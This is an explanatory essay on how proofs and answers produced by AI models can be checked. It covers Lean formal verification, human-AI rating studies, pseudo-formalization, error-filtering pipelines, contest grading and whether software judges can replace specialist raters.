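A proof checker avoids shared blind spots because it applies fixed rules instead of judging how plausible an argument looks. In Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and theorems already proved. If the file passes with no gaps, the formal theorem follows from its axioms, however long the proof is.

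A Lean proof can have gaps, though. The command "sorry" lets a file compile with part of a proof missing, and "axiom" lets the author assume a statement without proving it. A short script can list both. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in research-level number theory. The contest's reviewers accepted none of the code in submissions that used such commands, and 58% of the code in the other Lean submissions.

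The script can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. For example, Lean's whole numbers start at zero, and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives zero (3 − 5 = 0), so Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for whole numbers a and b. Someone who reads that theorem as ordinary arithmetic will believe something false. In a research paper, the same kind of mistake may be in the definition of an object that only a few specialists use.

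According to Sorani and colleagues, a person verifying a Lean proof has to inspect only the definitions, the axioms used and the statement of the problem. This can turn weeks of reading into a much shorter job, but it still takes someone who knows the field. The reviewers examined four Lean submissions for an open conjecture in the Challenge. One was a complete and correct proof, and another proved only partial results. The other two had major problems and had not formalised the conjecture.

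Writing the formal version used to be the main obstacle. In 2026, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues wrote in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that formalising research mathematics could take experts months or years, partly because Lean's libraries lack many of the concepts it needs. OpenAI's software later formalised the company's Navier–Stokes proof in less than a day, so that estimate is already too high for some results. But a few days after OpenAI's October release, most of the problems in it had no complete certificate. Work in medicine, law or tax usually can't be formalised, because nobody can write "good advice for this client" as a theorem.

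### Helping a person without deciding for them

When a specialist still makes the decision, a model can save them time by writing critiques that each describe a fault and where it is. The specialist can then read that passage and decide whether the objection holds, instead of searching the whole answer. But a specialist who reads only the critiques won't find the faults the model missed.

OpenAI's CriticGPT was an early test of the idea in 2024. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), the model did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. If that holds in general, adding a person to a strong critic model raises the cost without improving the result.

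Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a way for a person to add to the software's work. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers that careful raters had labelled accurate or inaccurate. A program searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its final verdict was the most common of the 50 judgments, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict. The other raters came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific and had no particular skill in checking facts.

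| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, average | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| Program alone | 87.7% |
| Program, with people judging the 280 sentences it was least sure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also shown the program's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The program was right on only 60.5% of those 280 sentences, while the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. Judging by the last row, people who saw the evidence got about 85% of them right. They judged only 15% of all the sentences, so most of the saving came from not asking them about the rest.

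People relied too much on the program when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quotations. As raters gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping them, and help that pushed them toward a verdict made them less accurate.

Results on harder questions were less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people without specialist knowledge, who were told that a model was right most of the time, but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. In the other study, people researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with step-by-step guidance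 from the model. With or without the guidance, people became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed facts the model lacked. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, so cross-examining it does not explain the advantage. As models learn more, lay raters will have fewer facts to add.

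These experiments don't show that assisted lay people can match specialists. Jain's team compared the lay people's judgments with careful raters' labels for ordinary sentences, and Recchia's team compared them with known answers. A fair test would have both groups judge the same technical items with the same help, because Huang and colleagues' research specialists also did much better once they could review evidence that software had gathered.

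### Rewriting a proof in checkable pieces

A formal proof is easy to check partly because each piece states exactly what it assumes and what it proves. Barkallah and colleagues tried to keep this advantage without a formal language, using a method called pseudo-formalization, which a model carries out.

1. It rewrites the proof as short modules in ordinary language, each with its assumptions, its conclusion and the argument between them. It can then compare the rewrite with the original and correct differences.
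2. It checks each module separately, taking for granted the conclusions of any other modules the argument uses.
3. It goes through the reported errors, sets aside typos and harmless ambiguities, and gives a verdict on the proof.
4. It repeats the process several times and fails the proof if any run finds an error.

One solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem established that a certain set of numbers never contains both d and −d, but later used this result as though all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but not the second. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart. The rewritten version put the earlier conclusion next to the step that misused it, and the checker found the mistake.

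The researchers tested the method on 16 solutions from First Proof's June batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. One run of the method found 66% of them, compared with 54% when the same model read the proofs whole. In both cases, about 77% of the objections matched an error the referees had reported. A specialist who checked every objection would waste a little under a quarter of the effort, and would still miss about a third of the errors unless they also read the rest of the proof.

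The method had more trouble with published papers. It was run with a smaller model on 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and it missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some of these may have been real errors that the authors never disclosed.

### Letting software reject, and people read the rest

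An evaluator looking for rare correct proofs can use software to filter out invalid ones, so that specialists read only what passes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on the share of valid solutions the software may wrongly reject, such as 5%, and then aims to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

In their program, one model looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half and each quarter, and lists everything suspicious. Another takes the suspected errors one at a time and decides whether each is imaginary, minor or fatal. It repeats each decision 16 times, and the program rejects the solution if the model calls any one error fatal often enough.

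The split helps because confirming a named error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues gave the same model both tasks on First Proof solutions and measured how well its scores separated good cases from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.68 judging whole solutions and 0.90 judging specific errors.

The saving in specialists' time depends on how rare valid solutions are. If a share p of the solutions is valid, and the software rejects a share r of the invalid ones and f of the valid ones, the number of solutions that specialists read for each valid one they find is

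1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − f))

The table assumes that one solution in 20 is valid. The rejection rates come from the researchers' tests on First Proof solutions. These tests used an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and set a 5% limit on wrongly rejected solutions.

| Filter | Invalid solutions rejected | Solutions read per valid one found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| 16 votes by one model | 35.9% | 13.8 |
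| Separate search and confirmation | 58.0% | 9.4 |
| The same, with the confirming model trained for the task | 62.3% | 8.5 |

Splitting the roles reduced the invalid solutions that people had to read by an average of 46% compared with voting across the researchers' benchmark tests, and training raised the reduction to 57%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the rejection threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the results, while an evaluator with new problems would have to set it in advance. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately used weak models to imitate problems beyond a judge's own ability.

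Specialists can also check the same software's findings. With stronger models, it reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The main results survived after revision, so the mistakes were not fatal. But each paper claimed to solve a central problem in its area, and OpenAI's own models had missed the mistakes. The software also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory, after human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI tools had missed it.

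### A million lines of code from one contest

Software helped reviewers at a realistic scale in the Ramanujan Challenge, a contest in July and August 2026 that drew 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Sorani and colleagues built a pipeline for grading them. Software first ran every program, reported whether it worked, and listed any gaps in the Lean files. One model call then summarised the written proof and another summarised the code, each without seeing the other's material. A third call compared the two summaries and listed conflicts. The human reviewers used the results to decide where to look hardest, but still read the submissions in full.

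The researchers tested how much the pipeline helps a model judge working alone. They had three models grade 137 submissions as correct, partial or seriously flawed, with and without the pipeline, and compared the verdicts with those of the human reviewers.

| | Written proofs, without | Written proofs, with | Code, without | Code, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with reviewers | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
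| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Wrongly marked correct, share of all verdicts | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

The gain on code was real but started from a low base. Calling every piece of code "partial" would also have agreed with the reviewers 54.2% of the time. On written proofs, the pipeline mostly made the models stricter. They wrongly passed fewer proofs but marked down 35.8% of correct ones, up from 28.4%.

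The human verdicts are also a weaker standard than they look. One person graded each part of a submission, and that person read AI summaries first and could ask an AI assistant questions. If a summary misled the reviewer, a model that made the same mistake would be marked correct. Having other reviewers grade even a few dozen submissions without seeing the summaries would have shown how much this mattered.

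### Could software replace most specialist raters?

The strongest argument for replacing specialists with software starts with price. At the average of $125 an hour that Mercor's chief executive has quoted, 45 minutes of a specialist's time costs about $94, enough for Grayzel's cheapest software judge to grade nearly 60,000 proofs. Specialists are also an imperfect standard, since some of GTBench's pairs of graders agreed with a kappa of only 0.48.

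Software may already outperform the specialists an evaluator can realistically get. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. They rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's points positively on every criterion, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer and 36.2% for the worst-rated. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a study of reviewing at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, found that people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on six of nine criteria, including identifying technical errors.

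Even if software takes over the grading, specialists could still audit a random sample of the judge's passes. If around one in seven passes is wrong, checking about 190 would measure that rate to within five percentage points. The sample doesn't have to grow when the judge grades a million proofs instead of a thousand.

The best argument against replacing specialists is that an audit of software judges against human grades doesn't carry over to new material. On Grayzel's 1,000 proofs, the rule that all three judges must pass a proof accepted 78% of the proofs that humans had passed and 7% of those they had failed. Grayzel also ran the judges on ProofBench, a collection of 435 olympiad-level proofs, where the rule passed 14%. Correcting for the error rates from the first collection would lower that estimate to about 10%, but experts had passed 22%. The correction made the estimate worse because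 the rule accepted only 59% of the ProofBench proofs that experts had passed. The ranking of the judges also reversed, and the worst judge on the first collection was the best on the second.

The same problem arises when the model under evaluation changes, which is usually why an evaluation is run. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of judge and model against known answers. This check matters most when the model is better than its judge, because the judge will mark down correct work it can't follow.

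The reviewing studies also contain evidence against replacing human reviewers with AI. The best-rated human reviewers were factually correct on 92.3% of their points, six to ten percentage points more than the AI reviewers. At AAAI-26, 49.4% of respondents said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed.

The judges also had specialist help that isn't included in their price. Grayzel's judges read a reference solution to every problem, and QEDBENCH's used criteria that experts had refined. Without such material, the olympiad judges never got above 0.53. But once a specialist has written the solution and the marking scheme, software can apply them to thousands of attempts at very little cost.

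On balance, the evidence supports having software do most repeat grading where a specialist has already supplied the answer, but not the grading of new results or of a model that may be better than its judge. The judges in these studies were mostly models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones will probably need less help. To find out how much less, specialists would have to grade a fresh sample of the new model's work before seeing the judge's verdicts.
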